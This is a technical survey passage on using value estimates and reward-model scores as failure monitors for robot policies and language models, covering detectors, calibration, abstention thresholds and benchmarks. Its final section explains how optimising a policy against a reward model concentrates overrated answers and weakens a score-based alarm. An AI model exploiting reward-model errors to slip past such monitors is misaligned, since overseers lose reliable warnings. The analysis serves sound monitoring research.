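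With this target, the value measures progress. A run that will fail and a run that will succeed have identical targets until the mistake, so even a perfect model could not predict the mistake. Its value would also fall slowly afterwards. Ten seconds after a failure at the cheese stage, the target has fallen only from 0.41 to 0.34. Every successful run also passes through 0.34, about 54 seconds before the end, so a fixed threshold would not work.

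Gradual change is useful in training, where the advantage is the difference in value between nearby moments. If the target dropped to zero at the failure and stayed there, every later action would have an advantage of zero, even if it made things worse. An alarm instead needs a large change as soon as the mistake begins. Sa and colleagues therefore gave ValueFormer a second output, with a target of 0 during a marked mistake and 1 at all other times. Subtracting this output from 1 gives the probability that a failure is in progress. A run that succeeds overall can still supply examples of mistakes, such as a missed grasp that the robot then retries successfully.

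In one test run, an outside disturbance made the robot skip the lettuce. The failure probability rose to 1.00 and triggered an alert, while the smooth value had barely moved.

A comparison of five smooth targets shows the same conflict. The success-then-decay target was the easiest to learn, with a validation loss of 0.0005 against about 0.002 for each of the others. Each loss is relative to its own target, so it doesn't measure accuracy. But this target also separated successful and failed runs least, with average predicted values 0.14 apart, compared with 0.25 to 0.31 for the four targets that dropped to zero after the failure. Sa and colleagues also tried to serve both purposes with a single output but found no discount factor that worked. A longer history window suited the smooth value but hid the moment when a mistake began.

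The alarm signal may be good enough for training, though. Sa and colleagues retrained the policy in two ways, once using advantages from the smooth value and once leaving out frames that the failure output had flagged. Each retrained policy completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 for a policy retrained without either signal. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

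### Learning from operators who step in

Marking mistakes by hand is too slow for a fleet of robots. Sa and colleagues instead made labels from the sandwich station's remote-control records, which already show when a human operator takes over. Operators react after a mistake has begun, so each failure label starts 1.5 seconds before the takeover. The team leaves the 3.5 seconds before that out of the failure output's training, because it is unclear whether the mistake has begun by then.

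The test used 24 held-out runs from a set of 134 runs with 333 takeovers. Both versions of the model used a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of normal frames. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged frames that are real mistakes, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Hand-marked mistakes only | With intervention labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
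| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator reacted | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

All 48 versions with intervention labels had higher average precision than all 6 without them, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky training run. But the ground truth in this test also came from interventions. Sa and colleagues acknowledge that most of these figures measure agreement with the operator, who may step in too early or miss a mistake. They make an exception for the warning time because it uses the raw record of takeovers. However, the model learned from labels that begin 1.5 seconds before a takeover, which probably accounts for part of the warning.

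The warnings came before the operator reacted but several seconds after the actual failure. Similarly, the values of language-model critics fell only after an error had led to a visible contradiction. At two readings a second, a 5% false alarm rate means about six wrongly flagged readings per minute for each robot, although requiring several flagged readings in a row would remove some of these false alarms.

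Running the monitor also slowed the policy, which had about 100 milliseconds to produce its next commands and needed 58.6 on its own. With ValueFormer running beside it, one in ten policy calls took more than 100.6 milliseconds. Faster image processing cut ValueFormer's time per reading from 266 to about 52 milliseconds, and the policy again finished with time to spare.

All of these results come from one task at one station, and Sa and colleagues did not compare ValueFormer with any other failure detector.

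### General evaluators and staged failures

Other developers train value models that can score any robot on any task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models without task-specific examples and 7 set-ups with a single demonstration of each task. Some models were built for robotics, and others, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, are general-purpose. The benchmark has 2,792 test recordings covering 35 tasks for two-armed robots, with 15 of the tasks in simulation and 20 on real robots.

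The best argument for reusing a deployed policy's critic is that it has learned from that policy's characteristic mistakes. None of the models in this benchmark is such a critic, and the recorded mistakes are human ones, because people performed every run by remote control, including the failures. A low score in this benchmark therefore doesn't rule out that a monitor trained on one robot's own runs would work well.

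Tracking progress is the easier part of monitoring a robot. Liu, Du and colleagues correlate a model's scores with time over a successful run and multiply by 100, so 100 means the scores put every moment in the right order. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98.51, and TOPReward-32B reached 93.59. TOPReward asks a vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the likelihood of a positive answer as its score.

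A score could do well on this test just by rising with time. To check for this, Liu, Du and colleagues played each recording forwards and then backwards, so that the robot appeared to undo its work. They averaged the correlation for the forward half, where the score should rise, with that for the backward half, where it should fall. TOPReward-32B averaged 25.32. If its forward half matched its earlier 93.59, its backward half was about −43, so its score tended to keep rising while the task was being undone. GPT-6.1 Sol still averaged 96.23.

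### Finding the mistake

The benchmark tests how a score responds to failure in two ways. In the first, failure localisation, Liu, Du and colleagues find the largest fall in the score, ignoring small reversals, and treat the peak before it as the predicted start of the mistake. The error is the gap between the predicted and true starts, as a percentage of the run's length. A score that never falls gets the largest error possible for that run.

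The second test, recovery reasoning, uses runs that begin with similar mistakes and continue in different ways. A model passes a run only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage:

- If nobody corrects the mistake, the score must fall during the mistake and not rise afterwards.
- If a correction works, the score must fall during the mistake, rise during the correction and keep rising once the correction has worked.
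- If a correction fails, the score must fall, rise during the attempt and fall again when the attempt fails.

The table gives results for six of the models. "Success ranking" is the percentage of pairs in which a successful run ends with a higher score than a failed run of the same task. Lower is better for the localisation error, and higher is better for the other measures.

| Model | Success ranking | Forward progress | Forwards and backwards | Localisation error | Recovery reasoning |
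|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.43 | 98.51 | 96.23 | 29.72 | 32.53 |
| Flora | 89.95 | 94.17 | 83.36 | 25.46 | 26.50 |
| RoboMeter-4B | 81.29 | 86.05 | 89.43 | 29.76 | 24.83 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.81 | 93.59 | 25.32 | 36.99 | 15.98 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 72.63 | 20.44 | 36.95 | 35.66 | 33.80 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, one demonstration | 86.36 | 93.05 | 93.74 | 28.40 | 38.75 |

The best models are good at judging finished runs and following progress, but poor at responding to mistakes. Flora had the lowest localisation error, yet always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of 25% if mistakes were spread evenly over the runs. By contrast, RoboFAC, which was built to analyse failures, tracked progress badly but had the best recovery score of any model without a demonstration.

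The results for recovery reasoning look worse when broken down by type of run. A model that guessed the direction at each stage at random would pass 25% of the runs with uncorrected mistakes, 12.5% of those with successful corrections and 12.5% of those with failed corrections. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42.7% of the successful corrections and 31.5% of the failed ones, but only 23.4% of the uncorrected mistakes. An alarm matters most when a mistake goes uncorrected, yet only 5 of the 24 set-ups passed more than 25% of those runs. One of the five was LIV, whose forward-progress score of 8.33 suggests that it responds to very little of what happens in a task.

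GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell during the mistake itself in 54% to 66% of runs, depending on the kind of run. An alarm triggered by a fall would miss the rest, at least at first. Both tests are also easier than live monitoring in one respect, because they use the complete recording, while a live monitor has to react to a fall without knowing whether a larger one will follow.

A robot can also fail by doing the wrong task well. To test whether scores reflect this, Liu, Du and colleagues kept a successful recording fixed and changed the object, action, placement or constraint in its instruction. The original instruction should produce the largest gain in score from start to finish. It did in 69.5% of runs for Flora and 46.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 1.2% for Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B. Robo-Dopamine's score usually didn't change when the instruction did, which suggests that it compares the robot with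 the demonstration and largely ignores the instruction.

### New robots and new surroundings

Liu, Du and colleagues repeated most of the tests with a different robot, and separately with different lighting, clutter and scenery. The leading models kept most of their ability to judge outcomes. GPT-6.1 Sol's success ranking score was 90.43 in the original tests, 90.25 with the new robot and 88.83 in the new surroundings. Its localisation remained about as poor as before, with errors of 27.81 with the new robot and 32.22 in the new surroundings.

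Tracking progress from memory was more fragile. In some tasks, the scene looks the same at different stages, so only the history shows how far the robot has got. On these tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's progress score fell from 89.82 to 78.01 with the new robot, and Flora's fell from 90.52 to 81.88.

However, models without a demonstration never adapted to the standard setting, so the changes may not have moved them further from their training data. The models with one demonstration are a better test of distribution shift. ProcVLM-2B adapts its weights to the demonstration. With the new robot, its success ranking changed little (from 83.04 to 84.01), but its progress score fell from 91.40 to 86.40. In new surroundings, its success ranking fell to 72.45 and its progress score to 77.84. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B lost about two points of progress score and six points of success ranking in new surroundings.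 Its training keeps the progress target unchanged when only the appearance of the scene changes, which may explain why its progress score fell less.

### Comparison with detectors built for the job

Papers on failure detectors built for monitoring use different tasks, policies and measures, so their scores can't be ranked against each other. Two papers, however, test a value model and purpose-built detectors on the same runs. Both use RoboMeter, a 4-billion-parameter value model trained to estimate progress from videos of successful and failed runs.

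Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, take their progress estimate directly from the policy. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations, learns to predict the share of the run that remains. It needs only successful runs for training. The alarm score compares the prediction p with the share that a normal run would have left at step t, where μ is the average length of a successful run:

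s = p − (1 − t/μ)

If a task normally takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain at step 60. A probe reading of 0.7 then gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

They compared the probe with RoboMeter and with SAFE, a classifier trained on both successful and failed runs to recognise failure from the same activations. The test used 600 runs of the policy π0.5 on six simulated tasks, and half of the runs were failures. The table shows detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate.

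| Detector | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, single moments | Failures detected by halfway | Failures detected by the end | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMeter, as released | 0.779 | 0.666 | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| RoboMeter, fine-tuned | 0.922 | 0.830 | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.788 | 19% | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, without memory | 0.930 | 0.894 | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
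| SAFE, with memory | 0.923 | 0.851 | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |

RoboMeter, a general value model, was a weak monitor until it had training data from these tasks. Fine-tuning on 300 successful and 300 failed runs more than doubled its detection rate and made it about as good as SAFE, though it used thousands of times as much compute. The choice of output also mattered. RoboMeter's second output, the probability of success, had an AUROC of 0.514 on whole runs, and fine-tuning did not improve it. This output seems the more natural basis for an alarm, but it is meant for judging a run at its end.

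The probe's results are impressive for such a simple method, but part of its score depends only on elapsed time. At step 130 of a task that normally takes 100, elapsed time contributes 0.3, even if the probe indicates that the task is finished. Failed runs tend to last until the time limit, so a timer alone might also separate them from successful ones fairly well. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report how the probe compares with a timer. That comparison would matter to an operator, because an alarm that sounds when a run goes over time is much less useful than one that sounds at the moment of the mistake.

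The activations contain information about progress. On successful runs, the probe's predictions accounted for 83% of the variation in progress. A similar probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built, accounted for 69%. Learning to act therefore seems to have made progress easier to read from the network, even though imitation training did not include predicting a value.

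The second comparison comes from *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026). ReAP uses a detector to estimate the current risk of failure from camera images, and a predictor to estimate the risk after the action chunk that the policy is about to carry out. The two resemble V and Q. ReAP raises an alarm when either risk crosses its threshold.

The main measure, balanced time-weighted accuracy, averages two numbers. One is the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The other is the average share of a failed run that remains when the alarm goes off, counting missed failures as zero. A monitor scores 0.5 if it never raises an alarm or always raises one immediately. Balanced accuracy ignores timing and averages the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The table covers ten simulated tasks and two policies, OpenVLA and π0.

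| Detector | OpenVLA, time-weighted | OpenVLA, balanced | π0, time-weighted | π0, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMeter, fine-tuned | 0.669 | 0.739 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| ReAP, detector only | 0.671 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.838 |
| ReAP, both parts | 0.701 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.865 |
| SAFE, without memory | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.758 | 0.869 |

RoboMeter was better than SAFE for OpenVLA and worse for π0. ReAP's detector was slightly better than RoboMeter throughout and took 9.7 milliseconds per reading, compared with RoboMeter's 109. Liu, Qing and colleagues also saw failed runs in which RoboMeter's progress estimate stayed fairly high, which fits the RoboValue results.

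ReAP's predictor was more accurate when it was given the actions the robot was about to take. Replacing the proposed action chunk with one from another run of the same task lowered its time-weighted accuracy for OpenVLA from 0.683 to 0.618, so the predictor was using the proposed action and not just the image.

### Labels for the good part of a bad run

Purpose-built detectors face the same labelling problem as ValueFormer, because a failed run usually contains many good steps. SAFE's original method labels every step of a failed run as a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), Park, Li and colleagues object that this mislabels normal actions. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and fails only when placing it in the bowl, the detector is trained to treat the grasp as a failure too.

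Park and colleagues train a failure detector without labelling individual steps. Their method requires the highest failure score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful run by a margin. It also finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it. The detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best earlier classifier in their tests.

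ReAP uses a cruder risk label that rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. This is wrong for a robot that drops the object in the first second, but Liu, Qing and colleagues found that it worked better than labelling every step as a failure, both for ReAP and for SAFE. The SAFE results in their table use the rising labels, so they are for a modified version of SAFE.

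RePO-VLA's labels also change gradually over a failed run, but their purpose is to preserve the good early actions so that the policy can learn from them. The detectors' labels start at low risk mainly to avoid false alarms in successful runs, which look like failed runs at that stage.

### Failures that look normal

The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if the policy's internal features are far from those in its training data, or if successive action chunks differ on where the robot's hand should go. The chunks can be compared because a robot usually carries out only part of each one before the policy plans again, so the plans overlap. The detector uses neither failed runs nor progress.

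VLA-FAIL added only about 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes. Its tests included real robots and a large set of simulated tasks, but they compared it only with three detectors based on action samples or the policy's training loss, not with SAFE or a value model. In the simulated tasks with π0.5, its average area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, was 0.72. The best of the other three detectors, which needs 32 action samples for each reading, scored 0.73.

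Seligmann and colleagues note that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features and plans may look normal. They suggest adding a vision-language model that judges the task itself. A progress estimate should in principle catch a robot that stops, since the task no longer advances. A robot that ignores its instruction is harder to detect, because a value model that barely responds to the instruction could also give that robot a high score.

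## What a reward-model score means outside training

A robot's progress estimate has a natural scale that runs from the start of a task to its end. The score of a preference reward model has no such scale, because its training depends only on differences between scores. The usual training method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

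Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the pair contributes this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt changes nothing, because the constant cancels:

[r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

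The constant can be different for every prompt, so the loss determines the score differences between answers to the same prompt, but not how scores compare across prompts.

Suppose two answers to a recipe request score 4 and 6, and two answers to a tax question score −3 and −1. Both gaps are 2, so the reward model gives the same probability, σ(2) ≈ 0.88, that people prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. But a monitor that blocks scores below 0 would pass both recipes and block both tax answers, even though the training comparisons give no reason to think the tax answers are worse.

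The usual benchmarks can't reveal this problem either. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows that the constant also doesn't change how answers to the same prompt are ranked or which of them is chosen as the best. A reward model can therefore do very well on a ranking benchmark and still be unsuitable for use with a fixed threshold.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends converting scores into probabilities with an extra calibration layer before using them for safety checks. This helps with the overall scale, but a layer that takes only the score as input can't correct for a constant that varies by prompt. If it maps higher scores to higher probabilities, it will give the worse recipe, which scored 4, a higher probability than the better tax answer, which scored −1.

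### What the constant contains

One network scores all prompts, so training doesn't set each prompt's constant independently. The constant could be mostly noise, or it could contain information about how good answers to that prompt tend to be.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether reward-model scores are informative across prompts. They used six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on comparisons and three on absolute ratings. The 378 prompts came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each model, they kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores across all prompts. These answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The level of the scores was therefore informative, even though the preference loss does not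 fix it.

They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve reference answers to the same prompt. This removes the constant and keeps the ranking within each prompt. The average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Selecting by adjusted score kept fewer answers to prompts with generally good answers and more to prompts with generally bad ones.

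On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, the constant looks much more like noise. The average human rating hardly differs between prompts, yet 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores is between prompts. A fixed threshold would therefore partly separate prompts from each other rather than good answers from bad ones. Models trained on absolute ratings also fall in this range, so such training doesn't guarantee scores that are comparable across prompts.

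The same thresholds also kept different shares of answers on the two datasets. Thresholds that kept 30% of answers on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but on HelpSteer2 they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. An operator who planned for a certain number of alarms would have got far fewer. The HelpSteer2 answers came from different sources and may have been better, so the drop in alarms isn't necessarily a failure. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski instead set thresholds to limit the share of poor answers, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

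### Ranking against reference answers

One repair replaces the score with a rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) samples K reference answers to the same prompt and computes the share that score lower than the answer in question, counting ties as half. Any change to the prompt's scores that keeps their order, such as adding a constant to all of them, leaves this share the same.

To see how much difference this makes, they took a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness and scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts. If scores and ranks agreed, every prompt's answers would lie on the same diagonal line when plotted. For most prompts they deviated clearly from the line, by an amount that varied from prompt to prompt. The same score can therefore be a good result on one prompt and a mediocre one on another. (Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, but it concerns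 agreement with ranks, not with how often answers are correct or safe.)

Ranking takes a lot of compute in a deployed monitor, because the system would have to generate and score reference answers for each live request. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 reference answers per prompt, which they could prepare in advance because they knew the training prompts. Their error bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a rank based on 100 answers is within 0.14 of its true value. With 12 answers, the bound increases to 0.39.

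A rank also doesn't measure an answer's absolute quality. Reference answers to any prompt have ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an alarm for ranks below 0.1 would flag about 10% of them on every prompt, whether the reference policy always answers that prompt well or always answers it dangerously. Ranks can identify an answer that is unusually bad for its prompt, but they can't show that a whole task is beyond the system's competence.

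### Fixing the level during training

Another repair is to have people compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a pair to come from the same prompt. If people compare a recipe with a tax answer, the two prompts' constants no longer cancel, and the loss determines the difference between them. With enough such comparisons, only one constant remains for the whole model, and the choice of threshold can account for it. The paper also shows that, if scores are normally distributed, answers to different prompts differ more in score on average than answers to the same prompt, which should make the labels more reliable. But people then have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre tax answer, and they may not all mean the same thing by "better".

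Absolute ratings avoid such comparisons. If a model learns to predict a rating h for each answer, its average squared error on a prompt splits into two parts:

average of (r − h)² = variance of (r − h) within the prompt + (average r − average h)²

The last term penalises a wrong level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested its effect by training otherwise identical 1.7B models with the correct average ratings, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the term. The answers kept by the model with correct averages were rated 0.118 points higher than those kept by the model without the term, and 0.111 higher than those kept by the model with shuffled averages. The model without the term was slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on an ordinary ranking benchmark despite being worse for setting a threshold across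 prompts.

This approach requires a rating for every training answer, and the gain is modest, about a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Absolute targets can also produce scores that are consistently too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that off-the-shelf process reward models overestimate the chance that a partial mathematics solution will succeed, especially when a weaker model writes the solution or the problems are harder. Fine-tuning on 500 training questions reduced the error, even on unfamiliar competition problems, where standard methods that only rescale the finished score typically failed.

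A language model that acts as a judge can directly output a probability that an answer is correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used such a judge's probabilities as the reward while training a 1.7B policy, and compared them with an answer key on all 25,600 answers from a run. The judge slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy, with the average reward staying 0.04 to 0.06 below it for all 100 training steps. This stability is encouraging for monitoring a policy that changes, although longer or stronger optimisation could still make the judge's probabilities less accurate.

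### A separate score for harm

A single preference score combines qualities that an operator may need to measure separately. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone asking how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. They therefore train a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm.

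The cost model C learns from comparisons and from absolute labels. Annotators label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Each answer then adds this term to the loss, with s = +1 for a harmful answer and s = −1 for a harmless one:

−log σ(s × C(x, y))

This makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. A harmless answer with a cost of −3 adds about 0.05 to the loss. Raising every cost for the prompt by 5 would leave the comparisons between answers unchanged, but this answer would then have a cost of 2 and add about 2.13 to the loss. Later work has kept the same boundary. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats answers with a cost above zero as harmful.

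This requires the operator to have a second set of labels and run a second model. The cost model still learns from comparisons, which can distort the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the model must give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. In two examples of safe answers, the Safe RLHF cost model gave scores of 0.80 and 0.70 and classed both as unsafe, while the paper's classifier gave 0.05 and 0.35 and classed both as safe. These examples were selected, so they show that such false alarms happen but can't establish how common they are.

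*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) separates the qualities further by asking a judge model three questions about each answer. The judge gives the probability that the answer is harmful, the probability that it is a refusal, and a helpfulness rating on five levels. The question about harm instructs the judge to assess the content and ignore any claims the answer makes about its own safety. Separating refusals is useful for monitoring because a proper refusal can get a low helpfulness score when nothing has gone wrong. Each question needs a separate call to the judge, so a full assessment takes three calls per answer.

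### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers

All these repairs rely on labels or reference answers from some known setting. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of what happens in other settings. They took a small reward model trained to compare English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the preferred summary scored higher.

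| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar answers degraded the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. LeVine and colleagues found the same pattern when they inserted, deleted or replaced random words. Moderate changes to the answers lowered accuracy faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This better calibration is little help for monitoring, because confidence had only dropped to match the lower accuracy.

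The calibration error in the table is for the predicted probability that one answer beats another. Any constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels from that probability, so even zero error wouldn't make it safe to compare a single score with a threshold.

The model's rankings worsened surprisingly little when the prompts were completely random, which suggests they depended mainly on the answers. The level of a score depends more on the prompt. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Their models are newer and larger, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a ranking test could easily miss the loss of information needed to use a fixed threshold.

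### Scores implied by the policy

Some policies can supply a reward score without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on people's comparisons, and the finished policy implies a score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy before this training, and β is a constant. The score is high if training made the answer more likely. A monitor could record π(y | x) as the policy generates the answer, and would then need only one pass through the reference model. But the formula omits a term that depends only on the prompt, so these scores have the same problem with thresholds.

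*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared such implied scores with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences. On familiar data, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On five unfamiliar datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implied score's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. In separate tests, it did worse whether the prompts or the answers were unfamiliar.

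In a 2025 follow-up, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both types of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Implied scores were usually less accurate than the other type's when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but as good or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to a reliance on particular words. Training that raises the score of one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. A harmless change in the policy's style could therefore move a monitor's implied scores.

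Razin and colleagues also tested whether a model can recognise good answers only if it can produce them. They trained a 1B model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implied score ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model couldn't produce any correct routes. A score can therefore remain useful on tasks the policy can't do, at least if training has covered them.

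### Harmful answers

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested how much reward models encode about harm. They froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation, using 12,215 answers labeled for harm. On 1,000 new answers, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 90.9%. When the classifiers had to separate harmless, slightly harmful and harmful answers, the best accuracy was 87.3%.

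Two quite different models, with 13 and 2 billion parameters, both scored exactly 54.5%. This would happen if both classifiers gave every answer the more common label, which would mean they detected no harm. The models may have learned from preferences that had little to do with harm, but an operator couldn't know that from their general reputation as reward models.

Even the best result probably overstates what the ordinary score can do, because it came from a classifier that could use the whole representation and thousands of labels. The ordinary score has to combine harm, helpfulness and style in one number. An operator with that many labels would do better to train the classifier than to set a threshold on the score, though the reward model would still be a useful starting point.

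### Declining to answer

Despite these problems, a single threshold on a reward-model score has worked well in practice. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system from DeepMind that answers questions with a word-for-word quote as evidence. It works like this:

1. The system sends the question to Google Search and retrieves several documents.
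2. The language model writes up to 64 candidate answers, each with a quote from a document.
3. A 7B reward model scores every candidate, and the system selects the highest-scoring one.
4. If that score is below a fixed threshold, the system replies "I don't know" instead.

The reward model learned from 33,242 pairs of answers that people had compared. It also learned to predict whether people had judged each answer, on its own, to be both plausible and supported by its quote. The final loss was the average of the losses on these two tasks.

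Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5 ("Explain like I'm five"). Human raters judged 80% of the factual answers and 67% of the explanations to be plausible and supported. When the system declined the 30% of questions whose answers had the lowest reward-model scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%. For human-written answers to the factual questions, the figure was 83.5%, with no questions declined. Using the reward-model score to decide which questions to decline also worked better than using the probability that the language models gave to their own answers.

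These figures imply approximate error rates for the score as an alarm:

| | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers withheld (detection rate) | 65% | 58% |
| Good answers withheld (false alarm rate) | 21% | 16% |
| Share of withheld answers that were bad | 43% | 63% |

Withholding answers at random would give 20% and 33% in the last row, so using the score roughly doubled the share of withheld answers that were bad. The false alarm rates are high, but an unnecessary "I don't know" does little harm. The same rates would be much harder to accept if each alarm stopped an agent halfway through a task.

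The conditions favoured a global threshold. All the questions asked for facts or explanations, the reward model had been trained on questions from the same two datasets, and people had supplied absolute labels. It is unclear how much the labels contributed, since they were used to train a separate prediction and may have improved the preference score only indirectly. The percentages are also uncertain by several points because there were so few questions.

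More recent work supports abstention, though with a score designed for it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trains a probe to predict which of a language model's reasoning attempts will fail, and abandons those attempts. Across two models and two datasets, abandoned attempts would have been wrong more often than attempts overall at every abstention rate tested. They would also have been wrong more often than attempts abandoned by any of the alternative methods.

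GopherCite's reward model had another limit that no threshold could remove, because its training labels recorded whether answers were supported, not whether they were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract false answers, raters judged 59.3% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer as plausible and supported, so a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have accepted it.

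## What happens to a score that a policy was trained to raise

GopherCite used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers and then to decide whether that answer was good enough to show. The first step makes the second harder, because an answer can come top by being good or by being overrated. Training a policy on a reward model's scores has the same effect on a larger scale. In theory, training with a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀ leads to

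π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. High-scoring outputs become more common whether or not they deserve their scores, and the bad outputs that the reward model could recognise become rare.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are good. The reward model gives a high score to 90% of the good answers and a low score to 90% of the bad ones. The two scores differ by 3λ, so training multiplies the odds of a high-scoring answer over a low-scoring one by about 20.

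| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good, high score | 450 | 857 |
| Good, low score | 50 | 5 |
| Bad, low score | 450 | 43 |
| Bad, high score | 50 | 95 |
| Detection rate of an alarm for low scores | 90% | 31% |

Training reduced the policy's bad answers from 500 to 138. An alarm for low scores now misses more than two thirds of those that remain, although the reward model hasn't changed. An answer that passes is still bad 10% of the time. The monitor used to reduce the share of bad answers from 50% to 10%, and now reduces it only from 14% to 10%.

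The problem can be worse in practice than in this example, which treats all high scores alike. Training pushes scores towards the very top of the range, where overrated answers may be especially common. It can also teach the policy kinds of answer that it almost never wrote before and that were not in the reward model's training data. Answers that pass the monitor then become less reliable too.

### Selected errors and inherited errors

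Reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar subjects and languages, but those errors can go either way because the inputs aren't chosen for their scores. Developers can measure the size of these errors with a labelled sample. Training a policy to raise the score favours outputs that the reward model rates highly, so the resulting errors are mostly overestimates. More training leads to more of them, and the policy can learn to exploit new errors after developers fix the old ones.

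Training cannot exploit an error that shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a constant added to every score. The same is true of a constant that differs between prompts, even though it makes a fixed threshold unreliable. The dangerous errors are therefore those that favour some answers to a prompt over others.

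A critic reproduces the errors of the reward it learns to predict. If a reward model scores a certain kind of wrong answer 0.9, an accurate critic predicts 0.9 when the policy is about to give such an answer. As the policy learns to produce these answers reliably, the critic predicts the reward more accurately but becomes less useful as a warning. This was largely not a problem for the critics in the mathematics experiments, because their reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

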